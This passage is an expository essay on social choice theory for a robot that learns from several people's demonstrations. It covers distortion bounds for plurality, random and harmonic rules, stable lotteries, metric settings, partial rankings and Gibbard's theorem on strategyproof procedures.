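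They tested it on a problem much like Ruth and Ines's. Three arms have the feature scores (1, 1), (2, −c) and (−c, 2), and both underlying weights are 1, so the first arm is best for any positive c. The first arm is a compromise, and people who put more weight on one feature tend to prefer the arm that scores 2 on it. With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, only about 22% of people have the first arm as their favourite, while the other two get about 39% each, so picking the most popular arm would give the wrong answer. In simulations with 500 people, the most popular arm was usually the wrong one until c reached about 1. The algorithm did poorly when c was extremely close to 0, but it found the right arm every time well before c reached 1.

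A robot can sometimes find a compromise that few people demonstrate, but it needs to know how the options are related and how people differ. With that knowledge, it can treat an even split between the two extremes as evidence that the underlying weights lie in the middle.

Real conflicts of interest remove that evidence. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that if people's reward functions are "wildly divergent", a policy learned from all of them together may not produce coherent behaviour. Their bound also weakens as people diverge. In the compromise household, Ruth and Ines each differ from their average by 0.3 on cooking and on gardening, which is as large as the average value of each chore. If σ is that large, a bound proportional to d × σ guarantees very little.

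The single-state algorithm would give a wrong answer rather than a vague one. Suppose half the people in a town have Ruth's utilities from the compromise household and half have Ines's, and each chore is treated as its own feature. The algorithm's technical condition holds, so it will run. But it assumes that each person's noise is independent across chores, while in this town everyone who values cooking more than average values gardening less than average. If the noise were independent and of equal size, more valuable chores would be the favourites of more people. Nobody in the town picks cleaning, so the algorithm would rank it as the least valuable of the three chores, even though it would serve the town best.

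## How much welfare can be lost when only favourites are known?

In the compromise household, a robot that always cooks for Ruth and Ines loses a quarter of the welfare it could have achieved. But many other households would lead to the same choices, and in some of them the loss is larger. To find the largest possible loss, we have to look for the worst utilities that would still lead people to choose as they did.

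*Distortion* measures this worst case. Suppose a rule f picks an option, possibly at random, using whatever it knows about people's preferences. Its distortion is the largest value, over all possible utility profiles, of

max W(a) / E[W(f)],

where max W(a) is the welfare of the best option for the group and E[W(f)] is the expected welfare of the option that f picks. A rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best option, and a rule with a distortion of 4 guarantees at least a quarter of the best achievable welfare.

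Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006 with software agents in mind that can compute exact utilities but vote by ranking the options. Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010), in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, give the example of rovers on Mars that must agree on one of a million joint plans. A rover would need about 20 million bits to send its utility for every plan on a scale of one to a million, but only 20 bits to name its favourite. Procaccia and Rosenschein found that plurality has a distortion of M − 1 by assuming that utilities have a particular structure, whereas Caragiannis and Procaccia needed only the unit-sum assumption.

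### Without a common scale

Some such assumption is necessary. Suppose Ruth wants the robot to cook, Ines wants it to clean, and the robot cooks. If cooking is worth 1 to Ruth and cleaning is worth 1,000 to Ines, the robot achieves a thousandth of the best welfare. Without a limit on Ines's value, this fraction can be arbitrarily small. A deterministic rule, which always picks the same option given the same information, therefore has infinite distortion.

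*Best of Both Distortion Worlds* makes the broader claim that no rule can achieve bounded distortion from ordinal preferences without modelling assumptions. That is slightly too strong if the rule may use chance. The expected welfare of a uniformly random option is the average of M non-negative numbers, which is at least 1/M of the largest. So a random draw has a distortion of at most M, even without normalisation.

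But without normalisation, nothing the robot learns about people's rankings can improve on that guarantee. Suppose there are M people, each with a different favourite. Whatever probabilities the robot uses, it picks at least one of these favourites with probability 1/M or less. If the person who favours that option cares about it vastly more than anyone else cares about anything, the robot can expect little more than 1/M of the best welfare. The robot could not identify that person even from full rankings. Without normalisation, distortion is therefore infinite for every deterministic rule, and no randomised rule can do better than one that ignores everybody. Distortion is more informative with unit-sum utilities.

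### Picking one option for certain

Plurality picks the option that is the favourite of the most people. Caragiannis and Procaccia's proof that plurality loses at most a factor of M² of welfare has three steps.

1. N people have M options to choose from, so the most popular option is the favourite of at least N/M people.
2. Each of them values it at 1/M or more, because a favourite is never worth less than that. Its welfare is therefore at least N/M².
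3. Nobody values any option at more than 1, so the best option has a welfare of at most N. Dividing N by N/M² gives M².

We can roughly halve this bound. Call the winner a and the best option b. Anyone who favours a third option values b at most at 1/2, and b has no more supporters than a, so everyone except a's supporters contributes at most N/2 in total to the welfare of b. The supporters of a contribute no more to b than to a. So W(b) is at most N/2 + W(a), and since W(a) is at least N/M², the ratio W(b)/W(a) is at most 1 + M²/2.

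For three chores, that makes 5.5. The following household reaches it.

| | Cook | Clean | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Omar | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ines | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

Ruth likes all three chores equally and happens to pick cooking. Omar likes cleaning and gardening equally and happens to pick cleaning. (Tiny changes to the numbers would make these strict preferences.) Ines picks gardening. Each chore has one vote, and if the robot breaks the tie by cooking, total welfare is 1/3, whereas gardening would have given 11/6.

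Breaking ties differently would not help, because whichever chore the robot picks, the one person who favours it might be as indifferent as Ruth is here, while the other two people both value the same other chore. The same construction works for any number of options if each is the favourite of equally many people. Therefore, no deterministic rule that uses only favourites can guarantee more than plurality does. Anshelevich and colleagues show that even a deterministic rule given full rankings would have a distortion of order M².

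With ten options, the worst-case factor is 51. With the rovers' million plans, it is about five hundred billion, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

Once the robot has seen the actual choices, it can often guarantee a smaller loss. Suppose a share s of the people favour the same one of M options. Each of the others can add at most 1 to the welfare of another option, while each supporter values the favourite at 1/M or more, so picking the favourite loses at most a factor of 1 + M(1 − s)/s. If everyone agrees, the factor is 1 and nothing is lost. If two of three housemates prefer cooking, it is 2.5. Household B, where cleaning was worth twice as much as cooking, came fairly close to that. The loss can be serious even with a large majority. With ten options and 80% support, the factor can still be 3.5, because the 80% may value their favourite only slightly more than the other options.

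A deterministic rule needs at least this much information. Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues prove in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* that its distortion is infinite if each person supplies fewer than log₂(M) bits. Suppose M people each value a single, different option. With fewer than log₂(M) bits there are fewer than M possible answers, so two of these people must give the same one, say the person who values only cooking and the person who values only cleaning. If everyone in a group gives that answer, the robot cannot tell whether they all value only cooking or all value only cleaning, so whatever it picks may be worth nothing to anyone.

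For a similar reason, a deterministic rule can have a finite guarantee only if it never picks an option that is nobody's favourite. Ruth and Ines could always be the all-or-nothing household, where cleaning is worth 0. So the rule with the best worst-case guarantee can never pick the compromise that Fickinger and colleagues worried about missing.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, think that counterintuitive results have limited the influence of distortion on the design of real voting systems. With unit-sum utilities, two respected voting rules have infinite distortion. These are Borda, which awards points for each place in a ranking, and Copeland, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head majority votes. Both can elect an option that everyone ranks second, which may be worth nothing. Plurality has the best distortion, even though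 it ignores most of the ranking and can elect a bad option because several good ones split the vote.

### Picking at random

A robot that ignores the demonstrations and picks an option uniformly at random has a better guarantee than plurality. Each of the N people has utilities that sum to one, so the total welfare of the M options is N and the average is N/M. The best option has welfare of at most N, which is at most M times the expected welfare of a random pick. With ten options, that factor is 10, compared with 51 for plurality.

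Randomised rules that do use the favourites can improve on this by at most a factor of two. To prove it, let M be even, and suppose people's favourites fall evenly on half of the options, so that each of those options is the favourite of 2N/M people. Nobody picks anything from the other half. The robot sees this and settles on a probability for each option. Let h be the option in the unpicked half that it is least likely to choose. Now suppose that everyone splits their utility equally between their favourite and h (with a tiny amount extra for the favourite, so that their choices are strict). Ignoring that tiny amount, the options have the following welfare:

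- h has N/2, because all N people value it at 1/2.
- Each option in the picked half has N/M, because 2N/M people value it at 1/2.
- Every other option has 0.

If the robot draws an option from the picked half, welfare is N/M. If it draws from the unpicked half, which contains M/2 options, it draws h with probability at most 2/M, so expected welfare is at most 2/M × N/2 = N/M. The robot's overall expected welfare is therefore at most N/M, while h would have achieved N/2, which is at least M/2 times as much.

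In this example, the demonstrations don't help the robot. It would also get N/M by drawing an option uniformly at random, and no use of the favourites can raise that. With ten options, no rule based on favourites can guarantee more than a fifth of the best welfare, and the random draw already guarantees a tenth. *Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences*, by Borodin, Halpern and colleagues, likewise treats the random draw as the best that a rule can do with favourites alone.

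A different question with the same number of possible answers would not help either. Mandal and colleagues considered every way of sorting utility functions into M answers, provided that everyone gets the same question and a person's utilities determine the answer. They proved that with log₂(M) bits per person, the result is "asymptotically no better than blindly selecting an alternative uniformly at random". A question with more possible answers can do better, and a full ranking reduces the worst-case factor to the order of √M.

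It may seem fairer to give everyone an equal chance of getting their way, by drawing a person at random and doing what that person likes best. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* reports that the distortion of this rule, called *random dictatorship*, is of order M^1.5, which is worse than the blind draw. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has 100 options:

- 900 people hardly care. Each values 50 options at 0.02: a favourite and the same 49 others as everyone else in this group. Their favourites fall evenly on 30 options outside those 49.
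- 100 people care a great deal. Each gives 0.5 to a favourite and 0.5 to one option that the whole group shares. Their favourites fall evenly on another 20 options.

The shared option has a welfare of 50, more than any other. A favourite from the first group has only 0.6 and one from the second group 2.5, so choosing a random person's favourite gives an expected welfare of 0.79, compared with 10 for choosing an option at random. Choosing a random person's favourite does badly because most people's favourite is worth little even to them and almost nothing to anyone else.

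### When cost is distance

All of these results allow people to have any unit-sum utilities, however unrelated. The results are very different if people and options are points in a space and each person prefers closer options. The aim is then to minimise the total distance from everyone to the chosen option, and distortion is the worst-case ratio of the rule's expected total distance to the lowest possible total distance. The distances must satisfy the *triangle inequality*, meaning that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

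Under this assumption, choosing a random person's favourite gives an expected total cost less than 3 times the optimum, however many options there are. Let o be the option with the lowest total cost C(o), and let d(i, o) be its distance from person i. Suppose the robot draws person i, whose favourite is a.

1. Person i is at least as close to a as to o, so the distance between a and o is at most 2d(i, o).
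2. Everyone else could reach a by going to o first. So a costs each of the other N − 1 people at most 2d(i, o) more than o does, and it costs person i no more than o.
3. The total cost of a is therefore at most C(o) + 2(N − 1)d(i, o).
4. Averaged over everyone the robot might draw, d(i, o) is C(o)/N. The expected cost is at most (3 − 2/N) × C(o).

The worst case can still come from missing a compromise. Imagine ten roads, each 1 km long, that meet at a crossroads. One person lives on each road, a few steps closer to its far end than to the crossroads. The town can put a post office at the crossroads or at the far end of any road. Everyone's favourite is the end of their own road, but a post office at any one of these ends makes people travel 14 km in total (0.5 km for one person and 1.5 km for each of the other nine). If it were at the crossroads, which is nobody's favourite, they would travel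 only 5 km. The ratio of the two totals is 2.8, which is the bound for ten people. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) uses a similar star-shaped example to show that a rule sometimes has to consider options that nobody ranks first.

The robot still has to use chance. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (Kempe, 2019) proves that a deterministic rule that uses only favourites has a distortion of at least 2M − 1, and plurality has exactly that distortion. Suppose the town has ten possible sites, nine of them side by side in the centre and the tenth 1 km away. Of every hundred people, ninety live in the centre and divide their votes evenly among its nine sites. The other ten live halfway to the distant site and slightly prefer it, so all ten sites tie. If the distant site wins, people travel 95 km in total,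 which is 19 times the optimum of 5 km for a central site. Choosing a random person's favourite would give an average total of 14 km, or 2.8 times the optimum.

Kempe also found a randomised rule for favourites alone whose distortion is at most 3 − 2/M, the lowest that any rule with the same information can guarantee. It usually picks a random person's favourite, but with probability 1/(M − 1) it instead picks an option with chances proportional to the square of its number of supporters, which favours popular options.

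Here favourites are nearly as useful as rankings. With full rankings, the best deterministic rules have a distortion of exactly 3. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) lowered the figure for randomised rules to 2.1248, and no rule can get below 2.1126. So with many options, full rankings reduce the worst-case factor only from about 3 with favourites alone to about 2.1.

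### When distance is a plausible model

The natural examples are physical locations, such as the site of a post office, and positions on a scale. If the housemates were setting a thermostat, each person's welfare loss could be the number of degrees between the setting and their ideal. Political views are another common example, with each issue as a dimension.

The triangle inequality rules out people who like two options that someone else finds very different. If Ines is close to cleaning and far from cooking, the two chores must be far apart, so Omar can't be close to both. This is reasonable for temperatures, because nobody can be close to both 17 and 25 degrees, but someone may well be delighted with either cooking or cleaning. The bound on random dictatorship depends on excluding such people. The model also needs no normalisation, because it assumes that a degree or a kilometre matters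 equally to everyone, which is itself a strong comparison between people.

*Best of Both Distortion Worlds* points out that the assumption may fail even in the standard examples. People may care whether a site is on their way to work, and voters may follow their friends or distrust a candidate whose views they share. Cost may also grow faster than distance, but if it is the square of distance, the argument above still works, with a factor of 9 instead of 3. Cai and colleagues defend the model by treating low distortion as evidence that a rule is sensible, whether or not any particular space describes reality. A rule has no information about the space, so low distortion means that it does reasonably well in every space that fits the rankings.

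A robot that knows only people's favourites has to choose which model to rely on, because a rule that is safe under one can perform poorly under the other.

| Rule | Distortion with unit-sum utilities | Distortion with distances |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 + M²/2 | 2M − 1 |
| Uniformly random option | M | infinite |
| Random person's favourite | order of M^1.5 | 3 − 2/N |

The columns are on different scales because the first compares welfare and the second compares distances. The random option has infinite distortion with distances because one of the options may be arbitrarily far from everyone. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* proves that every rule based on favourites alone faces a trade-off between the two kinds of distortion. If a rule's distortion with distances stays below a fixed number as M grows, its distortion with unit-sum utilities must be at least of order M^1.5.

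## How much do full rankings help, and how much of each ranking is needed?

No rule can guarantee more than 2/M of the best achievable welfare if the robot knows only each person's favourite among M options. If it knows everyone's full ranking and may choose at random, it can guarantee 1/(2√M). With 10,000 options, it can guarantee 1/200 with full rankings, compared with at most 1/5,000 with favourites alone.

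### The harmonic rule

Boutilier and colleagues proposed a simple rule that comes close to this guarantee. Each person gives 1 point to their first choice, 1/2 to their second, 1/3 to their third, and so on down to 1/M for the last. An option's total is its *harmonic score*. The robot then tosses a coin. On heads, it picks an option with probability proportional to the option's harmonic score, and on tails, it picks one uniformly at random.

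In both of the original households, Ruth and Omar rank the chores cook, clean, garden, and Ines ranks them clean, garden, cook. The harmonic rule gives cooking a score of 2.33, cleaning 2 and gardening 1.17, so the robot cooks 38% of the time, cleans 35% and gardens 27%. Expected welfare is 1.04 in household A, where the best chore gives 1.30, and 1.02 in household B, where the best gives 1.60. Always cooking, as the majority prefers, would have given 1.30 in A but only 0.80 in B. Compared with always cooking, the harmonic rule gives up a fifth of the welfare in A to reduce the loss in B from 50% to 36% of the best possible welfare.

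A person's k-th choice gets 1/k points because that is the most it can be worth to them, so an option's score is never lower than its welfare. Each person gives out 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M points in total, which is at most L = ln M + 1, so the scores of all the options add up to at most N × L.

Boutilier and colleagues use these two facts to prove that the rule's distortion is at most 2√(M × L). They compare the score of a, the best option for the group, with N√(L/M).

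1. If the score is at least N√(L/M), the score-based draw picks a with probability at least N√(L/M) / (N × L) = 1/√(M × L). The coin toss halves this. Even if every other option were worthless, expected welfare would be at least W(a) / (2√(M × L)).
2. If the score is lower, W(a) must be below N√(L/M) too. The uniform draw has an expected welfare of N/M, which the coin toss halves to N/(2M). Dividing N√(L/M) by N/(2M) gives 2√(M × L) again.

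So the robot either has a good chance of picking the best option or loses little by missing it. Setting the dividing line at N√(L/M) makes the two cases equally bad.

For 10,000 options the bound is about 640. For 100 it is about 47, slightly below the 50 that no rule based on favourites can beat, and for fewer than 15 it is weaker than the blind draw's factor of M. But the bound overstates the loss when there are few options. *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, by Ebadian and colleagues, calculates exact worst cases for up to five options. It first proves that there is always a worst case in which each person values their top few options equally and the rest at nothing. The harmonic draw in the table is the score-based draw without the coin toss, and a points lottery is any rule that awards points by place and draws an option with probability proportional to its total.

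| Worst-case factor | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random option | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Random person's favourite | 1.52 | 2.16 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Harmonic draw | 1.56 | 1.99 | 2.35 | 2.68 |
| Best points lottery | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |
| No rule can go below | 1.50 | 1.83 | 2.09 | 2.30 |

With two options, a ranking tells us nothing more than the favourite does, and the harmonic draw is slightly worse than drawing a random person's favourite. With five, the harmonic draw guarantees 37% of the best welfare instead of 25%, and no rule could guarantee more than about 43%. It doesn't need the coin toss here, partly because even a last place earns 1/M points, which already makes it partly a blind draw.

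### Why no rule can do much better

Suppose there are 100 options and people fall into ten equal groups, each with a different favourite. The rest of their rankings can be anything, and the robot may know them all. Whatever lottery the robot uses to pick an option, at least one of the ten favourites has a 1/10 chance or less of being picked.

Now suppose the people in that group value only their favourite, while everyone else is indifferent between all 100 options. The neglected favourite has a welfare of at least N/10, and every other option has at most N/100. The robot gets the neglected favourite at most a tenth of the time, which contributes at most a tenth of that option's welfare. The other options contribute at most N/100, which is at most another tenth. So the robot can expect at most a fifth of the welfare it could have achieved.

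With M options and √M groups, the same argument gives a factor of √M/2 for every rule, however it uses the rankings. Forming the groups requires at least √M people. Boutilier and colleagues devised the example but claimed only √M/3. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* that the example proves √M/2.

The example works because the rankings show each group's preferences but not which group cares about the outcome. The rankings are already complete, so longer ones would not help.

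### Stable lotteries

The harmonic rule's distortion really is of order √(M log M), so it exceeds the limit by a slowly growing factor. Boutilier and colleagues gave a more complicated rule that came closer to the limit. Ebadian and colleagues removed the growing factor with a rule whose distortion is at most 2√M.

Their rule begins with a shortlist of k options, which the robot draws at random. The method of drawing is a *stable lottery* if, for every option a, the number of people who prefer a to everything on the shortlist is below N/k on average. With shortlists of ten, for example, fewer than a tenth of the people would on average prefer any given option to all ten. Sometimes no single shortlist meets this bound, but a stable lottery always exists.

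The proof treats the choice as a game in which one player draws a shortlist and an opponent tries to name an option that many people prefer to the whole list. By the minimax theorem, it is enough to show that the first player could keep the average number of such people below N/k if they knew the probabilities with which the opponent names each option. They can do this by drawing k options independently with the same probabilities (and filling up the list if some coincide). The opponent's option is then one of k + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so each person strictly prefers it to all the others with probability at most 1/(k + 1). On average, therefore, at most N/(k + 1) people prefer it to the whole list, which is less than N/k.

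The voting rule uses shortlists of √M options. Half the time it draws a shortlist from the stable lottery and picks one of its members at random, and the other half it picks at random from all M options. Let a be the best option.

1. Everyone who does not prefer a to the whole shortlist likes some member at least as much as a. Each of the others values a at no more than 1. So the members' combined welfare is at least W(a) minus the number of people who prefer a to all of them.
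2. Averaged over the lottery, that number is below N/√M. The combined welfare is therefore at least W(a) − N/√M on average, and a random member of the shortlist has 1/√M of it, which is W(a)/√M − N/M.
3. A random choice from all M options has an expected welfare of N/M, which exactly makes up for the subtracted term. Since each half of the rule operates half the time, expected welfare is at least W(a)/(2√M).

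The proof assumes only that nobody values an option at more than 1 and that each person's utilities add up to at least 1, so it covers unit-range utilities as well as unit-sum ones. With unit-range utilities, the harmonic rule's distortion rises to slightly more than order M^(2/3). But the harmonic rule is strategyproof, which matters if people can benefit from misreporting their rankings.

### A shared second choice

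Suppose 100 people choose among 101 options. Each person has a different favourite, worth 0.51 to them, and they all have the same second choice, worth 0.49 to each of them. Every other option is worth 0 to them. The shared second choice has a welfare of 100 × 0.49 = 49, and each other option has a welfare of 0.51.

Total welfare across all the options is 100, so a uniformly random option has an expected welfare of 100/101, or about 0.99. The optimal welfare is 49, about 49.5 times as high. Drawing a random person's favourite is worse, with an expected welfare of 0.51, so the optimum is about 96 times as high.

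Under the harmonic rule, the shared option earns 100 × 1/2 = 50 points. Each person gives out 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/101, or about 5.197 points, for a total of about 519.7. The score-based draw therefore picks the shared option with probability 50/519.7, or about 9.6%, and the draw's expected welfare is 0.096 × 49 + 0.904 × 0.51, or about 5.17. Averaging this with the 0.99 from the uniform draw gives the rule an expected welfare of about 3.08. The shared option's welfare of 49 is about 16 times that.

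The harmonic rule cuts the loss to a third, but it still picks the shared option only about one time in nineteen. The stable-lottery rule does about as well. With shortlists of ten, 90 people would prefer the shared option to everything on any list that omits it, so a stable lottery must include it more than eight times in nine. But the rule picks from the shortlist only half the time, and then it picks just one of the ten members. Its factor is between 15 and 17, depending on the lottery.

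These particular rankings allow a much better choice. If the robot picks the shared option half the time and a random person's favourite otherwise, expected welfare is about 24.8, half of the optimum. A similar guarantee holds for any utilities that fit the rankings. Let W be the shared option's welfare. The 100 favourites have the remaining 100 − W between them, an average of 1 − W/100 each, so the lottery's expected welfare is half of 1 + 0.99W. No favourite can have welfare above 1 + W, because everyone except its one supporter likes the shared option at least as much. Since W cannot exceed 50, the lottery always comes within a factor of 2.02 of the best option.

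The factor of 16 therefore comes from using a general-purpose rule, and a lottery chosen for the particular rankings can have a much better guarantee. Boutilier and colleagues showed that the lottery with the best guarantee for any given set of rankings can be found efficiently by solving a linear program. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* gives a smaller program for the same task. In Ebadian and colleagues' tests with 1,000 simulated people and 60 options, the smaller program solved every case in under 150 seconds, while the older one failed to finish within three hours for all but one type of population.

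### The top √M places

The lottery that worked well for the 100 people used only their first two choices. Borodin and colleagues studied the general case, in which a robot knows each person's top t options in order and nothing about the rest. They found that the best possible distortion is of the order of √M or M/t, whichever is larger. Longer lists therefore help until t reaches about √M, after which they cannot improve the order of the guarantee.

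Part of the reason is that the example used earlier to limit rules based on favourites extends to longer lists. Suppose everyone's top t options are spread evenly over one half of the options. Let h be the option in the other half that the robot is least likely to choose. If everyone splits their utility equally among their top t options and h, then h has welfare N/(t + 1), and each option in the first half has 2t/M of that. The robot rarely picks h, so no rule can guarantee a factor below M/(2t). This limit falls as t grows and reaches √M/2, the limit for full rankings, when t = √M.

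Borodin and colleagues showed that √M places are enough by adapting the stable lottery. The robot fills in the missing part of each ranking arbitrarily, then draws a shortlist of √M options as before. Some people may now appear to prefer a member of the shortlist to the best option a only because of how their ranking was filled in. For these people, a is outside their real top t, so it is worth at most 1/t to each of them. The total loss from filling in the rankings is therefore at most N/t. For t = √M, this is no more than the N/√M loss already included in the proof. The factor rises from 2√M to at most 4√M.

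Here is what this means for 10,000 options.

| What the robot knows | No rule can guarantee a factor below | A known rule guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Favourites | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Top 10 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Top 100 | 50 | 400 |
| Full rankings | 50 | 200 |

In a ranking of 10,000 actions, an ordered list of the top 100 takes about 1,300 bits, while the full ranking takes about 118,000. That first 1% improves the guarantee at least twelvefold over knowing only each person's favourite. The remaining 99% can improve it at most eightfold, a limit that does not depend on M. An eightfold gain could still matter in practice, so a guarantee of the best order is not necessarily the best guarantee.

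Borodin and colleagues also adapted the harmonic rule so that options a person ranks below t-th place get no points from that person. At t = √M, this rule is worse than the stable lottery by only a logarithmic factor, and the robot doesn't have to find a stable lottery.

### Without chance, rankings hardly help

For deterministic rules, the worst case stays at order M² even with full rankings. Anshelevich and colleagues prove this with an example. In the case of ten options, eight are each the favourite of an eighth of the people. The other two, x and y, are nobody's favourite, but half the people rank x second and the other half rank y second. People with the same favourite also have the same second choice.

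The robot cannot safely pick x or y, since people may value only their favourites. So it picks one of the other eight options, for example one whose supporters rank x second. Those supporters may be indifferent between all ten options, which makes the robot's choice worth only N/8 × 1/10 = N/80. The half of people who rank y second may value y and their favourite equally, with a utility of 1/2 for each. Including the N/80 from the indifferent people, y then has a welfare of N/4 + N/80, which is 21 times that of the robot's choice. With M options, the factor is about M²/4.

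Plurality's factor for ten options is 51, so rankings could reduce the worst case by at most a little more than half. The known improvement is smaller for fewer options. Among deterministic rules that award points by place, the best that Ebadian and colleagues found in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* has a factor of 5.5 for three options, the same as plurality. For five options, its factor is 11.4, compared with 13.5 for plurality.

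When there are fewer people (N) than options (M), plurality's distortion is only of order N × M, as *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes, so it is less severe for a small household with many options. These results also assume that people rank perfectly. Alipour and Goyal prove that if people's comparisons are noisy, Borda and Copeland, which use the whole ranking, have a distortion that does not grow with M.

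### Ruth and Ines again

In Ruth and Ines's compromise household, cleaning was the best chore, with a total utility of 0.8. Suppose instead that Ruth's utilities for cooking, cleaning and gardening are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and Ines's are 0, 0.1 and 0.9. Both still rank the chores as they did before, but cleaning is now the worst chore, with a total of 0.2 against 0.9 for each of the others.

The argument that gave linear regret for favourites therefore applies to full rankings too. For these two households, the best the robot can do is clean on two evenings in nine, which loses about 0.078 in average welfare per evening in both. It would keep losing that much every evening even if Ruth and Ines revealed their full rankings on the first.

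If the robot knows only each person's favourite, the most it can guarantee this pair is 4/7 of the best welfare. It does this by cleaning with probability 1/7, and cooking and gardening with probability 3/7 each. By the result on the form of worst cases, we only have to check households where each person's utility is split equally among their favourite and some, all or none of the other chores. There are sixteen such households, and the robot gets at least 4/7 of the best welfare in each.

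Adding the rest of the rankings does not raise this figure. Suppose the robot cleans with probability 1/7 or less. If Ruth and Ines each split their utility equally between their favourite and cleaning, then cleaning has a total of 1 and the other chores 1/2 each, so the robot's expected total is at most 1/2 + 1/14 = 4/7 of the best possible total. Suppose instead that it cleans more often than that. Then cooking or gardening, or both, must have probability below 3/7. Assume gardening does (the argument for cooking is symmetric). If Ruth is indifferent and Ines values only gardening, then gardening has a total of 4/3 and the other two have 1/3 each. The robot's expected total is less than 1/3 + 3/7 = 16/21, which is 4/7 of the best possible total. Both sets of utilities fit the full rankings, after tiny changes to break ties.

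So rankings do not improve the worst-case guarantee in the example that motivates asking for more than favourites. They would help if Ruth ranked gardening second, since gardening would then be one person's favourite and the other's second choice. But when two people's rankings are exact opposites, we cannot tell from them whether the middle option is a good compromise.

### What "needed" can mean

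Fickinger and colleagues wanted people to provide "information about their entire utility function, not just their optimal arm". Their mechanism obtains only a ranking, and the guarantee they derive for it, of order √(M log M), is that of the harmonic rule. This supports a weaker claim than the quotation suggests. Neither favourites nor rankings are enough to find the best option with certainty. With unit-sum utilities, a robot that is allowed to randomise needs more than favourites to improve the order of its worst-case guarantee, but an ordered list of about √M options is enough.

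Instead of ranking the options, people could mark every option that is worth at least some fixed amount to them, which gives some information about strength of preference. According to *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026), one such threshold allows a randomised rule to reach order √M, and two allow it to reach order M^(1/3), which no ranking can match.

The need for long lists also depends on how utilities arise. If each person's disutility is their distance from the chosen option, favourites alone keep a randomised rule's factor below 3. A deterministic rule needs much longer lists. Borodin and colleagues cite a result by Kempe that its factor is at least (2M − t)/t if it uses only each person's top t places. With 100 options and each person's top ten, the factor is at least 19, compared with 3 for full rankings. To keep the factor bounded as M grows, the robot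 needs lists whose length is a fixed share of M, so √M places are too few.

Full rankings help most clearly when the robot doesn't know which of these models applies. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* shows that they largely remove the trade-off faced by rules that use only favourites. With full rankings, deterministic and randomised rules can each come close to the best possible guarantee under both models at once. The same paper proves that this result does not extend to rules that use only the top t places of each ranking.

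## How can people be led to reveal their whole ranking through their actions?

People in control of a robot have no reason to use it for their second choice while their first is available. To learn more than their favourites, the robot has to change what people gain from their actions. But people who know that the robot learns from them may misrepresent even their favourites.

Ruth, in household B, values cooking at 0.40, cleaning at 0.35 and gardening at 0.25. Suppose the robot watches one demonstration from each housemate, then does the chore shown most often, breaking ties at random. If one of the others shows cleaning, the other shows gardening and Ruth honestly shows cooking, the three chores tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she shows cleaning instead, cleaning wins, which is worth 0.35 to her, but the robot would wrongly conclude that cleaning is her favourite.

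A person can help teach a robot by departing from their own best action when it is learning from them alone, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect this. But when the robot learns from several people, one of them can use such a departure to keep it from doing what is best for the group.

### People do adapt to what a machine learns from

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and tested it on 750 people. They told some participants that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it relied mainly on how long they listened to each song. The first group used the two buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. Behaviour also differed between participants who expected personal recommendations at the end and those who did not. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said that they adapt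 their behaviour on the platforms they normally use. Some ignore songs they like so that they don't get too many similar ones.

The experiment shows that many people think about what a machine will infer from their actions, and that one sentence about the algorithm can change what they do. It does not show that people mislead a machine at one another's expense, because these listeners were steering their own recommendations.

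People may also act more generously than self-interest would dictate. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, in which players negotiated over payouts of one to six dollars. Players who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. A robot that assumed their choices were purely self-interested would misjudge what they wanted for themselves.

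### Gibbard's theorem

Could a robot use a procedure that nobody can gain by manipulating? Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, considered every procedure in which a finite number of people each choose from finitely many strategies, and their choices determine a lottery over finitely many options. He called a procedure *straightforward* if everyone, whatever their utilities, has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. He proved that when people use those strategies, every straightforward procedure amounts to a lottery over procedures of two simple kinds:

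- In a *unilateral* procedure, only one person can influence the outcome. For example, the robot might let Ruth choose the chore, or let her choose from a fixed menu of lotteries over chores.
- In a *duple* procedure, the outcome is always one of two fixed options. For example, the robot might rule out cleaning before anyone acts, then let the majority decide between cooking and gardening.

A demonstration is a strategy in this sense, so the theorem applies to a robot that learns from demonstrations, as long as people care only about what the robot does afterwards. A lottery over unilateral procedures can take everyone's preferences into account, so Fickinger and colleagues are too pessimistic when they conclude that the only straightforward ways of learning from demonstrations are "not acceptable mechanisms".

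The harmonic rule is a lottery of this kind. *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections* (Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh, 2018) describes its score-based half as drawing a person at random and then picking that person's k-th choice with probability proportional to 1/k. Ruth's ranking matters only if the robot draws her, and she then wants her best options in the places with the highest probabilities. Nobody can influence the other half, a uniform draw, so the rule as a whole is strategyproof.

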